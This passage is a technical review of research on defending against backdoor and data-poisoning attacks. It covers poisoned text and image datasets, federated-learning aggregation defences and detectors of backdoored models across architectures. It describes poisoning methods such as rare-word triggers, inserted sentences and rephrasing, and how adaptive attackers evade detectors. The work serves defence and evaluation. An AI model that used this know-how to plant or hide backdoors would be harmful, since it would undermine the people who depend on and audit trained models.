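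They tested the filters on four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), OLID (offensive posts), AG News (news topics) and QNLI (pairs of texts, labelled by whether one follows from the other). Each attack poisoned 20% of the training set by inserting rare words, inserting a sentence, or rephrasing the text. For the word filter, each cell gives the share of clean examples removed, then the share of poisoned examples missed.

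| Attack | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 3.6%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 24.6%, 0.0% | 3.9%, 0.0% | 5.5%, 0.0% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| Rephrasing | 26.5%, 1.2% | 1.1%, 1.2% | 12.1%, 25.9% | 2.9%, 0.5% |

The filter missed almost no poisoned examples when the attacker inserted words or sentences, and He and colleagues describe the resulting defence as near-perfect. Older filters that look for outliers in a trained network's features were much less reliable. One based on principal components missed more than half the poisoned examples in all 12 tests. One based on clustering missed between none and all of them, depending on the test. A filter that used trusted clean examples missed at most 2.4% in 11 of the tests, but 80.9% in the other, where the attacker rephrased film reviews.

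Rephrased news articles were the hardest case for the word filter. Adding grammar to the filter reduced the share of poisoned examples it missed from 25.9% to 7.2%, but the combined filter removed 32.1% of the clean articles. About 1,550 of the roughly 60,000 remaining articles, or 2.6%, would be poisoned. That is more than the 1% that was enough to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, though the share needed may differ for text.

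The filter's main risk is that it removes legitimate cues. He and colleagues adopt the premise that a legitimate simple feature should be spread evenly across labels, but "awful" appears mostly in negative reviews because of what it means. The score measures the strength of a correlation, not its cause, so only the size of the score separates "mb" from "awful". That size depends heavily on how much data the attacker poisons. A poisoning rate of 20% makes triggers unusually conspicuous, but if "mb" appeared in only 100 reviews, all labelled negative, its score would be 10, below that of "dull" in the example above.

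In some tests, filtering already removed many clean examples. When the attack inserted a sentence into film reviews, the word filter deleted about 13,000 of the 54,000 clean examples. The inserted sentence probably contained common words, which the filter then treated as suspicious wherever they appeared. He and colleagues accept such losses because they consider missing a poisoned example much worse than deleting a clean one. Deleting clean examples could sometimes even help. Models for judging whether one sentence contradicts another often rely on words such as "nobody" and "never", and a filter could reduce their reliance on this natural spurious feature.

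### What defence papers usually test

Both studies follow conventions that may make a defence look better than it is. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, mostly at nine leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most papers used about three datasets and between one and five attacks, typically with visible triggers and changed labels.

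Evaluations of defences also often omit important measurements. Papers at AI conferences reported the attack success rate for about 65% of defences but clean accuracy for only about 48%. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Without clean accuracy, an attack success rate can be meaningless, since a network that has lost everything it learned also doesn't respond to the trigger. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model that has not been attacked, and only about 5% reported running time.

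By these standards, Zhang and colleagues were more thorough than most. They used familiar attacks and small datasets, but they reported clean accuracy, running time and results without an attack. Like about 58% of the papers, they also considered attacks adapted to the defence, and they reported that an adapted BadNets attack had a success rate of 4.3%.

### Results under a common protocol

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They applied five attacks to four network architectures, poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data, and ran every defence with the default settings from its published code. They tested the causal defence and *Trap and Replace*, among other defences, but no method based on IRM or domain-adversarial training.

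The table shows results for four defences with 1% of the data poisoned, averaged over attacks and architectures. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy. Neural Attention Distillation repairs a trained model using clean data, and Metasift tries to select a clean subset of the data before training. The first row gives the published results for undefended networks, averaged over all poisoning rates.

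| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74%, 75% | 74%, 71% |
| Causal defence | 46.0%, 59.9% | 27.8%, 32.7% |
| *Trap and Replace* | 18.1%, 55.2% | 2.9%, 14.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 33.2%, 64.5% | 50.0%, 0.1% |
| Metasift | 22.7%, 12.3% | 0.2%, 70.8% |

Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Neural Attention Distillation was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but left the ImageNet models at chance accuracy. A defence's ranking on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

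The causal defence did far worse here than in the original study. On CIFAR-100, its attack success rate ranged from 13.2% to 46.0% depending on the poisoning rate. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.3% to 58.9%, and it was highest with 5% of the data poisoned and lowest with 20%. This erratic pattern seems more likely to come from unstable training, or from averages distorted by failed runs, than from a steady effect of the poisoning rate. In ten repeated runs of one CIFAR-100 test, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half the defences compared.

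The loss of clean accuracy is harder to attribute to the attacks, because even with no poisoned data the causal defence reached only 44.1% on CIFAR-100 and 31.2% on ImageNet, while undefended networks averaged about 80% and 69%. Its default settings are one possible cause. The first network processes 250,000 images in five passes through CIFAR-10, but about 6.5 million in five passes through ImageNet. By then it may have learned a good deal of real content, which the second network is trained to avoid.

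Abad and colleagues accept that keeping the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. They also did not repeat the tests on CIFAR-10, and two of their attacks were not among Zhang and colleagues' six. Their results make it unsafe to expect an attack success rate near 1% on a new dataset, though they do not refute the original figures. Better tuning might help, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate while tuning.

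## Experiments in federated learning

The defences in the last section worked on one pooled dataset, with no record of who had contributed which examples. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals, banks or phone users train a model together without sharing their data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model to some or all of the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on private data.
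3. Each participant returns an update, which lists the change to every parameter of the network.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the result to the model.

The server never has the training examples, so it cannot check them for poisoned data. If a malicious participant sends an update that contains a backdoor, averaging the updates can spread the backdoor to every participant's model.

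In federated learning, each participant is a natural domain for invariance methods, because participants have different cameras, patients or handwriting and the server knows who sent each update. Comparing updates also avoids IRM's problem in Case B, where the clean domain had no triggered images to compare. A change that only makes the model respond to a red square doesn't help participants whose images have no red squares, so a defence that keeps only changes that help many participants is less likely to keep it.

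### The Invariant Aggregator

*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) bases a defence on this idea. If two participants' updates move a parameter in the same direction, the defence treats a step in that direction as useful to both. It compares only the signs of the updates because many parameters of a trained network barely affect its error on ordinary data. Honest updates to those parameters are small, so one large malicious update can outweigh them in an average.

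With N participants, and g_i for participant i's update to one parameter, the server does the following for each parameter:

1. Measure agreement, |(1/N) Σ_i sign(g_i)|. It is 1 if all the signs match and 0 if they are evenly split.
2. If agreement is below a threshold τ, leave the parameter unchanged. This step is known as an AND-mask.
3. Otherwise, discard the αN largest and αN smallest values, rounding αN up, and average the rest. This average is called a trimmed mean.

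Suppose there are five participants, the fifth is malicious, α is 0.2 and τ is 0.6. Parameter 1 helps the model recognise objects, and parameter 2 matters only for the trigger.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from participants 1–4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 |
| Update from participant 5 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| Agreement | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plain average | −0.44 | 0.6 |
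| Trimmed mean | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Invariant Aggregator | 0.4 | 0 |

The plain average moves both parameters in the attacker's direction. The mask alone would not help with parameter 1, where agreement is high enough to pass but the average still has the wrong sign. The trimmed mean alone would move parameter 2 slightly in the attacker's direction, and such steps can add up over many rounds. Agreement on parameter 1 exactly equals τ. The method as described in the paper's text keeps the parameter in this case, as the proof requires, but the paper's formula would mask it.

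### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The models that honest participants would reach by training alone are within a bounded distance of one another.
- The attacker's target model lies outside the region spanned by those honest models.
- Each update is its expected value plus random noise that follows a bell curve.
- The malicious share of participants is at most α, which is below one half, and τ = 1 − 2α.

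Their main theorem concerns a parameter that honest training and the attacker would move in opposite directions. Noise can flip the sign of an honest update. With the example's settings, one flipped sign among the four honest participants can be enough to mislead the trimmed mean, but it takes three to mislead the Invariant Aggregator. If each sign flips independently with 10% probability, the chance of at least one flip is 34%, and of at least three, 0.4%.

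The paper's formulas give different figures because they omit the number of ways to choose which participants' signs flip. For 20 participants, four of them malicious, with α = 0.25 and a 1% chance of a flip, the formula for moving in the honest direction gives 1.71, which is impossible for a probability. With the correct count, the comparison still favours the Invariant Aggregator over the trimmed mean.

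Another theorem covers the whole model by multiplying the probabilities of success for all its parameters. The network in the image experiments has about 11.7 million parameters. Even if the probability of success were 99.9999% for each parameter, the product would be less than 0.001%. The theorems therefore help explain why the method might work, but they do not guarantee that a large network will be free of backdoors.

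### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the method on classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, classifying the sentiment of Twitter posts, and detecting phishing emails from 45 numerical features. Each task had 100 participants, of whom 15 or 20 took part in each round. The attacker controlled 20% of participants in the photograph and email tasks and 10% in the Twitter task. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

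| Method | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.9%, 71.7% | 72.2%, 44.0% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| Mask alone | 67.2%, 65.5% | 65.2%, 49.3% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7%, 51.2% | 72.8%, 64.0% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| Invariant Aggregator | 67.7%, 0.1% | 68.7%, 29.6% | 99.9%, 0.0% |

Together, the two parts nearly eliminated the backdoor on two of the three tasks, but neither worked alone. On CIFAR-10, the next best defence that kept accuracy above 60% had an attack success rate of 25.0%. With both parts, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 also stayed below 5% for several other attacks, including one adapted to the mask.

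The attack was harder to stop on Twitter, where its success rate fell by only a third. Without any attack, the rate would have been 9.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants' text data have fewer features in common because sentiment depends on the whole sentence, whereas the shape of an object can be much the same across participants' images.

The method also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, from 71.8% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 69.1% on Twitter. The higher figures are from the no-attack baseline, which apparently used plain averaging.

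In all three experiments, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.25, for which the theorem requires a τ of 0.5. They used a τ of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for the other two, so the good results do not test the theorem directly.

### Honest participants who resemble attackers

The calculation in the example would be the same if participant 5 were honest and had the only sketches. The change to parameter 2 might then help the model recognise sketches, but the mask would still discard it. Agreement measures how many participants a change helps, but not why it helps only those participants. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes this as a general limit. Malicious participants cannot be distinguished from honest ones with unusual losses, so a guarantee of bounded error requires honest participants to be somewhat similar.

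Wang and colleagues partly tested this by making the mix of classes more uneven across participants. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.6% to 63.2%, while the attack success rate stayed at or below 0.1%. They did not report results for plain averaging at each level of unevenness, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss the mask caused. All the participants had the same kind of photographs, so the experiment varied how common each class was but not how it looked.

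Detectors that reject whole updates have similar trouble. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on CIFAR-10 with uneven classes and 20% malicious participants. AlignIns, which compares the directions and signs of updates, flagged 40–42% of honest participants but only 31–35% of malicious ones. FLAME, which groups similar updates, caught almost every attacker but also flagged 32% of honest participants. The paper's own method rechecks suspects using their behaviour over several rounds. It caught at least 99% of attackers and flagged 5–9% of honest participants.

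An average false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates for some participants. In six experiments in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), another detector rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five particular datasets. In a related test, the five datasets with the most rejections had a mix of labels similar to the others', so a simple check of class shares would not have identified them. Overall accuracy hardly changed during that test, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

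### Backdoors when participants come from different domains

In *DoBlock*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested defences on participants whose pictures differ in style. They used PACS, a set of digits from four sources, and three other collections of domains. In the main tests, they divided 20 participants equally among four domains and made 40% of those in each domain malicious. The table shows results on PACS for honest participants.

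| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.8% | 88.9% | 100% |
| FLAME | 78.4% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 80.8% | 52.6% | 100% |
| AlignIns | 62.9% | 56.0% | 42.2% |
| MASA | 77.6% | 59.3% | 12.0% |
| DoBlock | 92.3% | 88.2% | 2.2% |

FLAME and Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, did not stop the backdoor at all. They also cut accuracy on sketches by more than a third, while accuracy on photographs rose from 90.6% to over 97%. This suggests that they rejected honest participants with sketches and accepted malicious ones from more typical domains. Tan and colleagues did not test the Invariant Aggregator.

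Their own method, DoBlock, does not try to identify attackers. Each participant keeps a private classifier and shares only a small network, the "domain infuser", which adjusts visual style such as contrast and texture. A round works as follows:

1. Each participant receives the shared infuser, freezes the private classifier, and trains the infuser to recognise the picture's domain and to produce adjusted pictures that the classifier labels correctly.
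2. The participant then freezes the infuser and trains the classifier on the original pictures, adding the adjusted versions about half the time.
3. The server averages only the infusers.

An attacker's classifier therefore never reaches anyone else. On the digits, DoBlock had an attack success rate of 0.7% and an accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 99.4% and 82.0% for plain averaging. Tan and colleagues argue that the infuser cannot carry a link between trigger and label. But labels do influence the infuser's training, so the design alone is not enough to show this. The evidence is the low attack success rate across eight kinds of attack.

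DoBlock avoids the conflict between security and unusual domains by giving up a single shared classifier. A new participant with no labelled data would therefore have no classifier to use, although domain generalisation is meant to help such participants. Most of the benefit may come from keeping classifiers private, since removing the infuser's two main components lowered accuracy on PACS by only 1.7 points and left the attack success rate at 2.4%. The main comparison omits participants who train entirely alone, whose results would show how much sharing the infuser adds.

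### Results under common conditions

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared defences using the same data, networks and attacks, with 10% of participants malicious. It did not test the Invariant Aggregator, but it did test the trimmed mean and a close relative of the mask called Robust Learning Rate. Robust Learning Rate also counts signs for each parameter, but when agreement is low it reverses the average update instead of setting it to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that this can help an attacker. If the average is 0.5 despite an attacker's −0.1, reversing it gives −0.5, which moves the parameter in the direction the attacker wanted.

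The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the last 30 rounds of each attack. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, with one writer per participant, so its domains occur naturally. The "tuned" trigger is one the attacker has optimised against the model.

| Method | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, tuned trigger | FEMNIST, fixed trigger | FEMNIST, tuned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
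| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 100% | 65.2% | 97.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

Against the fixed trigger, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that it is not enough on its own. Robust Learning Rate did much better, but on CIFAR-10 the attack success rate still reached 100% in at least one round of every attack. It also severely damaged ordinary learning. When trained from scratch with no attack, the model reached 27.9% accuracy with Robust Learning Rate, compared with 74.8% with plain averaging and 70.8% with the trimmed mean.

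The Invariant Aggregator might avoid much of that damage, because skipping a change does less harm than reversing it. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, it was more accurate than Robust Learning Rate on both photographs and Twitter posts. But those tests did not include this kind of tuned trigger, and no defence in the BackFed comparison kept that trigger's attack success rate below 60%.

*BackFed* also shows how much detection rates depend on the set-up. FLAME caught only 11.5% of malicious updates with the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, although Abacha and colleagues had found that it caught nearly all of them on the same dataset. In the rounds counted, at least 10% of updates were malicious, but only 4.1% of those FLAME flagged were, so flagging updates at random would have been more precise. In rounds with no attacker, it flagged 39.3% of updates. The conference version of *BackFed* adds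 that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported performance, which makes older comparisons harder to trust.

### The share of malicious participants

Defences that rely on agreement need honest participants to outnumber malicious ones. Wang et al. and Abacha et al. both assume a malicious share below one half, but differences among honest participants lower this limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how quickly disagreement among honest participants grows with the size of their average update. The limit is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1, and one sixth if B is 2. This result applies to attackers who may send anything, and a backdoor could succeed at a smaller share.

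A rough calculation also gives a limit on the malicious share, m, that the mask can handle. On a parameter that matters only for the trigger, honest signs roughly cancel, so agreement is about m, and τ must be higher than m to block the change. On a parameter where all honest participants agree and all attackers oppose them, agreement is 1 − 2m, and τ must be no higher than that to keep the change. Both conditions can hold only if m is below one third. For larger shares, the defence depends on the trimmed mean to limit the attacker's influence.

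The same reasoning applies to unusual domains. If a change helps only one domain, its agreement is about equal to that domain's share of participants. The mask can therefore keep the change and still block the trigger only if the domain has more participants than the attacker. In Tan and colleagues' tests, each domain had 25% of the participants and the attacker had 40%, so no value of τ would have both kept such a change and blocked the trigger.

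These limits apply to the participants in each round, not just to the whole group. With α = 0.25, at most five of the 20 participants in a round can be malicious. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, about 17% of rounds will exceed that limit. A limit on the malicious share also offers little protection if one person can register many accounts.

Some defences tolerate larger shares of malicious participants because they do not rely only on a vote. The attack success rate against DoBlock stayed near 2% on PACS with only one honest participant in each domain, since honest participants never adopt anyone else's classifier. Subramanian and colleagues varied the number of malicious participants from one to five out of ten. The attack success rate was 1.3% with one and 8.2% with five, although with five it had reached 14.3% by the final round. Their detector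 could compare new updates with a record of 50 earlier attack-free rounds. Without that record, the server would have no majority to follow if half the participants were malicious.

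## Experiments on detecting backdoored models across architectures

A server in federated learning can compare participants' updates with one another. Someone who downloads a single model can instead train other models, some clean and some with backdoors, and look for differences between the two groups. Several detectors automate this, but they often fail when the downloaded model has a different architecture (arrangement of layers) from the models used to train the detector. ArcGen, a 2025 method, treats each architecture as a domain and trains the detector to use features that are stable across architectures.

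### Detectors trained on models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, proposed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The defender needs a small set of clean data, and must be able to send inputs to the suspect model and receive its class probabilities. The method works as follows:

1. Train 2,048 clean "shadow models" on the small dataset, each from a different random starting point.
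2. Train 2,048 backdoored shadow models, choosing a random trigger, target label and share of poisoned data for each.
3. Send the same ten query images to every shadow model and join its answers into one vector. With ten classes, the vector has 100 numbers.
4. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this vector whether a model has a backdoor.
5. While training the meta-classifier, adjust the pixels of the queries by gradient descent so that the answers of clean and backdoored models are easier to tell apart.

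The random triggers in step 2 follow one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m marks the pixels that change, t is the trigger pattern and α is its transparency. Marking a few pixels with α = 0 gives a solid patch, and marking the whole image with α near 0.9 gives a faint overlay.

MNTD can detect backdoors even when its shadow models are much less accurate than the models under test. On CIFAR-10, the shadow models were 39% accurate and the test models 61%, but MNTD still had an AUC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for overlays. Its average AUC across tasks involving images, speech, text and electricity records was 0.97. MNTD also detected backdoors that attackers had inserted by editing a trained model, although no shadow model had a backdoor of this kind.

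Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, developed a similar method. It learns M query images z₁, …, z_M and a classifier h by minimising

Σ_n loss(h(f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ Σ_m R(z_m)

where f_n is the n-th training model, c_n records whether it has a backdoor, and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each query becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to react to part of it. With ten queries, the AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 to 0.96 on traffic signs, even though the test models had different triggers from the training models. While training the detector, Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random units in the models, hoping to make the queries work on more architectures.

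### Failure on unfamiliar architectures

The original tests suggested that both methods transfer fairly well. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on dog-versus-cat classifiers from five of six architectures and tested it on the sixth. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, but with only 32 test models per architecture, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Kolouri and colleagues found that their queries still worked on a different type of architecture, but less well.

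Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) trained and tested detectors on a collection of CIFAR-10 models with four architectures. Universal Litmus Patterns classified 68.6% of the models correctly. MNTD classified 92.5% correctly when adapted to use full access to the models, but 64.2% in its original form. On three sets of models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, both methods scored between 49% and 65%, where guessing would score about 50%. The four CIFAR-10 architectures appeared in both training and testing, so a mixture of architectures can make detection harder even when none of them is new to the detector.

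*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained two detectors, MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, on three architectures and tested them on those three and on three others. Averaged over three datasets and two attacks, MNTD's AUC was 0.84 on familiar architectures and 0.61 on unfamiliar ones. For Universal Litmus Patterns, the averages were 0.74 and 0.55. When the vectors of answers were plotted, models tended to cluster by architecture, so a detector that has learned where clean and backdoored ResNets lie has little basis for judging a MobileNet that lies elsewhere.

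In one test the AUC of Universal Litmus Patterns was 0.32, well below chance. The detector tended to score clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones, so the answers still carried information about the backdoor. Colour caused the same kind of reversal in the coloured digits.

MNTD did better on models trained to recognise ten classes from ImageNet. All of its AUCs for patch triggers there were between 0.73 and 0.88, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues found.

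### How ArcGen aligns architectures

ArcGen also sends learned queries to a model, but processes the answers further before the detector uses them. One training step works as follows:

1. Send the queries to a model and collect its class probabilities, p.
2. Pass p through two "alignment layers", which turn it into a feature vector Z.
3. From Z, one network predicts whether the model has a backdoor, and a discriminator predicts its architecture.
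4. Update the detector and the discriminator to make their own predictions more accurate.
5. Update the queries and alignment layers to make backdoors easier to predict from Z and architectures harder, using a gradient reversal layer.

Earlier methods used the raw probabilities as features, so training could make the features match across architectures only by changing the queries. Yang and colleagues argue that changing the queries is not enough, because different architectures produce different outputs even when trained on the same data. The alignment layers can correct for those differences after the model has produced its outputs.

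The discriminator encourages marginal invariance, which is a problem when class shares are unequal, but the defender can avoid this by building the training models in equal proportions. Yang and colleagues used 256 clean and 256 backdoored models of each architecture.

Matching the overall distributions could still pair clean models of one architecture with backdoored models of another, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of reversed labels. The detection loss discourages this because the defender knows the correct label of every training model. A further loss aligns individual backdoored models. For each attack, the defender plants the same trigger with the same target label in every training architecture. Every fifth pass through the data, ArcGen then reduces

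Σ_attacks [average of distance(Z_k, Z_l) over all pairs of models k and l with that attack]

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity. Aligning matched pairs is stricter than class-conditional alignment, which would only require backdoored models to look alike as a group. Matched pairs are rare in ordinary domain generalisation, since a photograph of a dog seldom comes with a sketch of the same dog in the same pose.

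The last component is random masking, which sets some of a training model's weights to zero to imitate a change of architecture. Universal Litmus Patterns similarly switches off units at random, but it still failed on new architectures.

### Results on unseen architectures

The evaluation used 16,896 models, including those that trained the detectors. The table shows the AUC for traffic-sign models with a patch trigger.

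| Architecture | In training? | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

ArcGen's AUC, averaged over the three datasets and two attacks, was 0.95 on familiar architectures and 0.84 on unfamiliar ones, so it closed much of the gap between them but not all of it. ArcGen also worked on vision transformers, which process images very differently from the convolutional networks used to train it. On the ImageNet models with patch triggers, its AUC for three transformers was between 0.80 and 0.88.

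A defender who doesn't know a model's architecture has to use the same threshold for every architecture. When Yang and colleagues scored all six architectures together, the AUC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.88 for the six taken separately. The same score therefore seems to mean different things for different architectures, even after alignment.

Part of the difficulty with EfficientNetB0 may lie in the models themselves. Yang and colleagues also tested MM-BD, which examines one model at a time without training on others, so it does not have to generalise to unseen architectures. For each class, it searches for the largest margin by which the model's score for that class can exceed its scores for the others, and treats an unusually large margin as a sign of a backdoor. Its AUC on EfficientNetB0 was 0.49 for traffic signs and 0.45 for CIFAR-10.

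But there is a usable signal in EfficientNetB0 models, because ArcGen detected their backdoors much better after training on other architectures. These results are again for traffic signs:

| Architectures in training | AUC on ShuffleNetV2 | AUC on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
| SENet18, ResNet18, simple network | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
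| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2, simple network | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Replacing the simple network with MobileNetV2 raised the AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.62 to 0.90, probably because EfficientNetB0 uses the same kind of building block as MobileNetV2. The higher AUC may therefore depend on having a similar architecture in the training set.

Adding the simple network back as a fourth training architecture lowered the AUC to 0.73. One possible explanation is Nguyen and colleagues' argument that extra domains can rule out useful features. If a sign of backdoors appears in the three modern architectures but not in the simple network, aligning all four may discard it. Each architecture had 512 models of its own, so a shortage of examples per domain does not explain the drop, though it might in Nguyen and colleagues' own test. Yang and colleagues leave the effect to future work. A defender has no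 way to choose the best training set for an unseen architecture, because the comparison in the table uses labelled models of that architecture.

### Which parts of ArcGen matter

Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the test with patch triggers on traffic signs:

| Version | ResNet18 (familiar) | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
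| No same-attack loss | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| No discriminator loss | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Neither alignment loss | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| No random masking | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| No alignment layers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With both alignment losses removed, ArcGen did about as well as MNTD, so the extra layers and the masking contribute little by themselves. Either loss alone restored most of the benefit. This is stronger evidence that an invariance term helps than the image benchmarks gave, because only the losses changed while the network and training data stayed the same.

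The last row shows that adversarial training broke down without the alignment layers. Yang and colleagues found that the training losses failed to converge in this version, and its AUC was close to chance even on ResNet18, where MNTD reached 0.89 without such layers. The row therefore doesn't measure how much information the layers add.

### New attacks and new image classes

A target model may differ from a detector's training models in its backdoor attack as well as its architecture. Yang and colleagues tested ArcGen on three attacks absent from its training, including the wave-pattern attack SIG. On handwritten digits with SIG, ArcGen's AUC on the three unfamiliar architectures was between 0.88 and 0.90, while MNTD's was between 0.69 and 0.82. ArcGen also did best on unfamiliar architectures for the other two attacks, WaNet and one that reduces the image's colour depth.

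Changing the image classes reduced detection performance more. Yang and colleagues trained the detector on models of ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models of ten other classes. For patch triggers, the average AUC over five unfamiliar architectures was 0.78, down from 0.86 when the classes were the same. MNTD averaged 0.66 on the new classes. The number of classes stayed at ten in this test. ArcGen's first layer takes a vector of fixed length, so a detector for ten-class models cannot be used on a traffic-sign model with 43 classes.

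An attacker who knows the detector can also train against it. Xu and colleagues found that such attackers could always evade ordinary MNTD. They proposed a version with random, secret meta-classifier weights, and its AUC under attack averaged about 0.89. ArcGen has no secret component, and its AUC over all architectures fell to 0.69 when attackers with full knowledge of it fine-tuned backdoored models to receive the same score as clean ones. Yang and colleagues consider ArcGen robust because MNTD did worse under the same attack, but an AUC of 0.69 would be of little use to a defender.

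### What is invariant here

Invariance training on poisoned images aims to stop a classifier from using the trigger, whereas ArcGen predicts whether a finished model has a backdoor. It tries to learn features that indicate a backdoor in any architecture by discarding the architecture's influence on the model's outputs. It does not identify the trigger or change the model, so any backdoor in a flagged model remains.

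This task suits invariance methods much better because nobody has tampered with ArcGen's labels. The defender built the training models and knows which ones have backdoors. The defender also chooses the domains and can plant the same backdoor in each.

The approach still assumes that backdoors leave similar evidence in different architectures. To test this, Yang and colleagues tried to train backdoored models with an extra loss meant to make their features similar within each architecture but different between architectures. The models remained accurate on clean images, but the attack success rate stayed near zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that most signs of a backdoor are the same across architectures. However, the experiment covered only three architectures and one attack, and the extra loss may have interfered with learning the trigger for some other reason.

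### Detectors that read the weights

A defender who has the model's weights can analyse them directly instead of querying the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoors with a logistic regression on about 1,000 individual weights, chosen because they differ most consistently between clean and backdoored models.

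The order of neurons complicates comparing weights across models. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent orderings, and training from random weights may arrive at any of them. The 17th weight in one model may therefore not correspond to the 17th weight in another.

Huster and colleagues sort the weights in each layer, which makes the result exactly invariant to the order of neurons. For example, if one model has the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9 in a layer and another has 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, both become −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Sorting requires no penalty term or set of training domains, but it discards information about which weights belong to the same neuron.

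| Models | Starting weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting greatly improved detection for models trained from random weights, but made it worse for models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network. Neurons in the fine-tuned models probably still line up from one model to the next, so their positions carry useful information that sorting discards. Invariance to neuron order therefore helps when that order varies arbitrarily between models.

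Sorting also helped when the trigger changed. Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on another, using models that classify pictures of clothing. The AUC was 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and 0.45 to 0.63 without. But in a TrojAI round where both the triggers and the general distribution of models differed between training and test, no version of their detector had an AUC above 0.56. The best competitor reached 0.93 using trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

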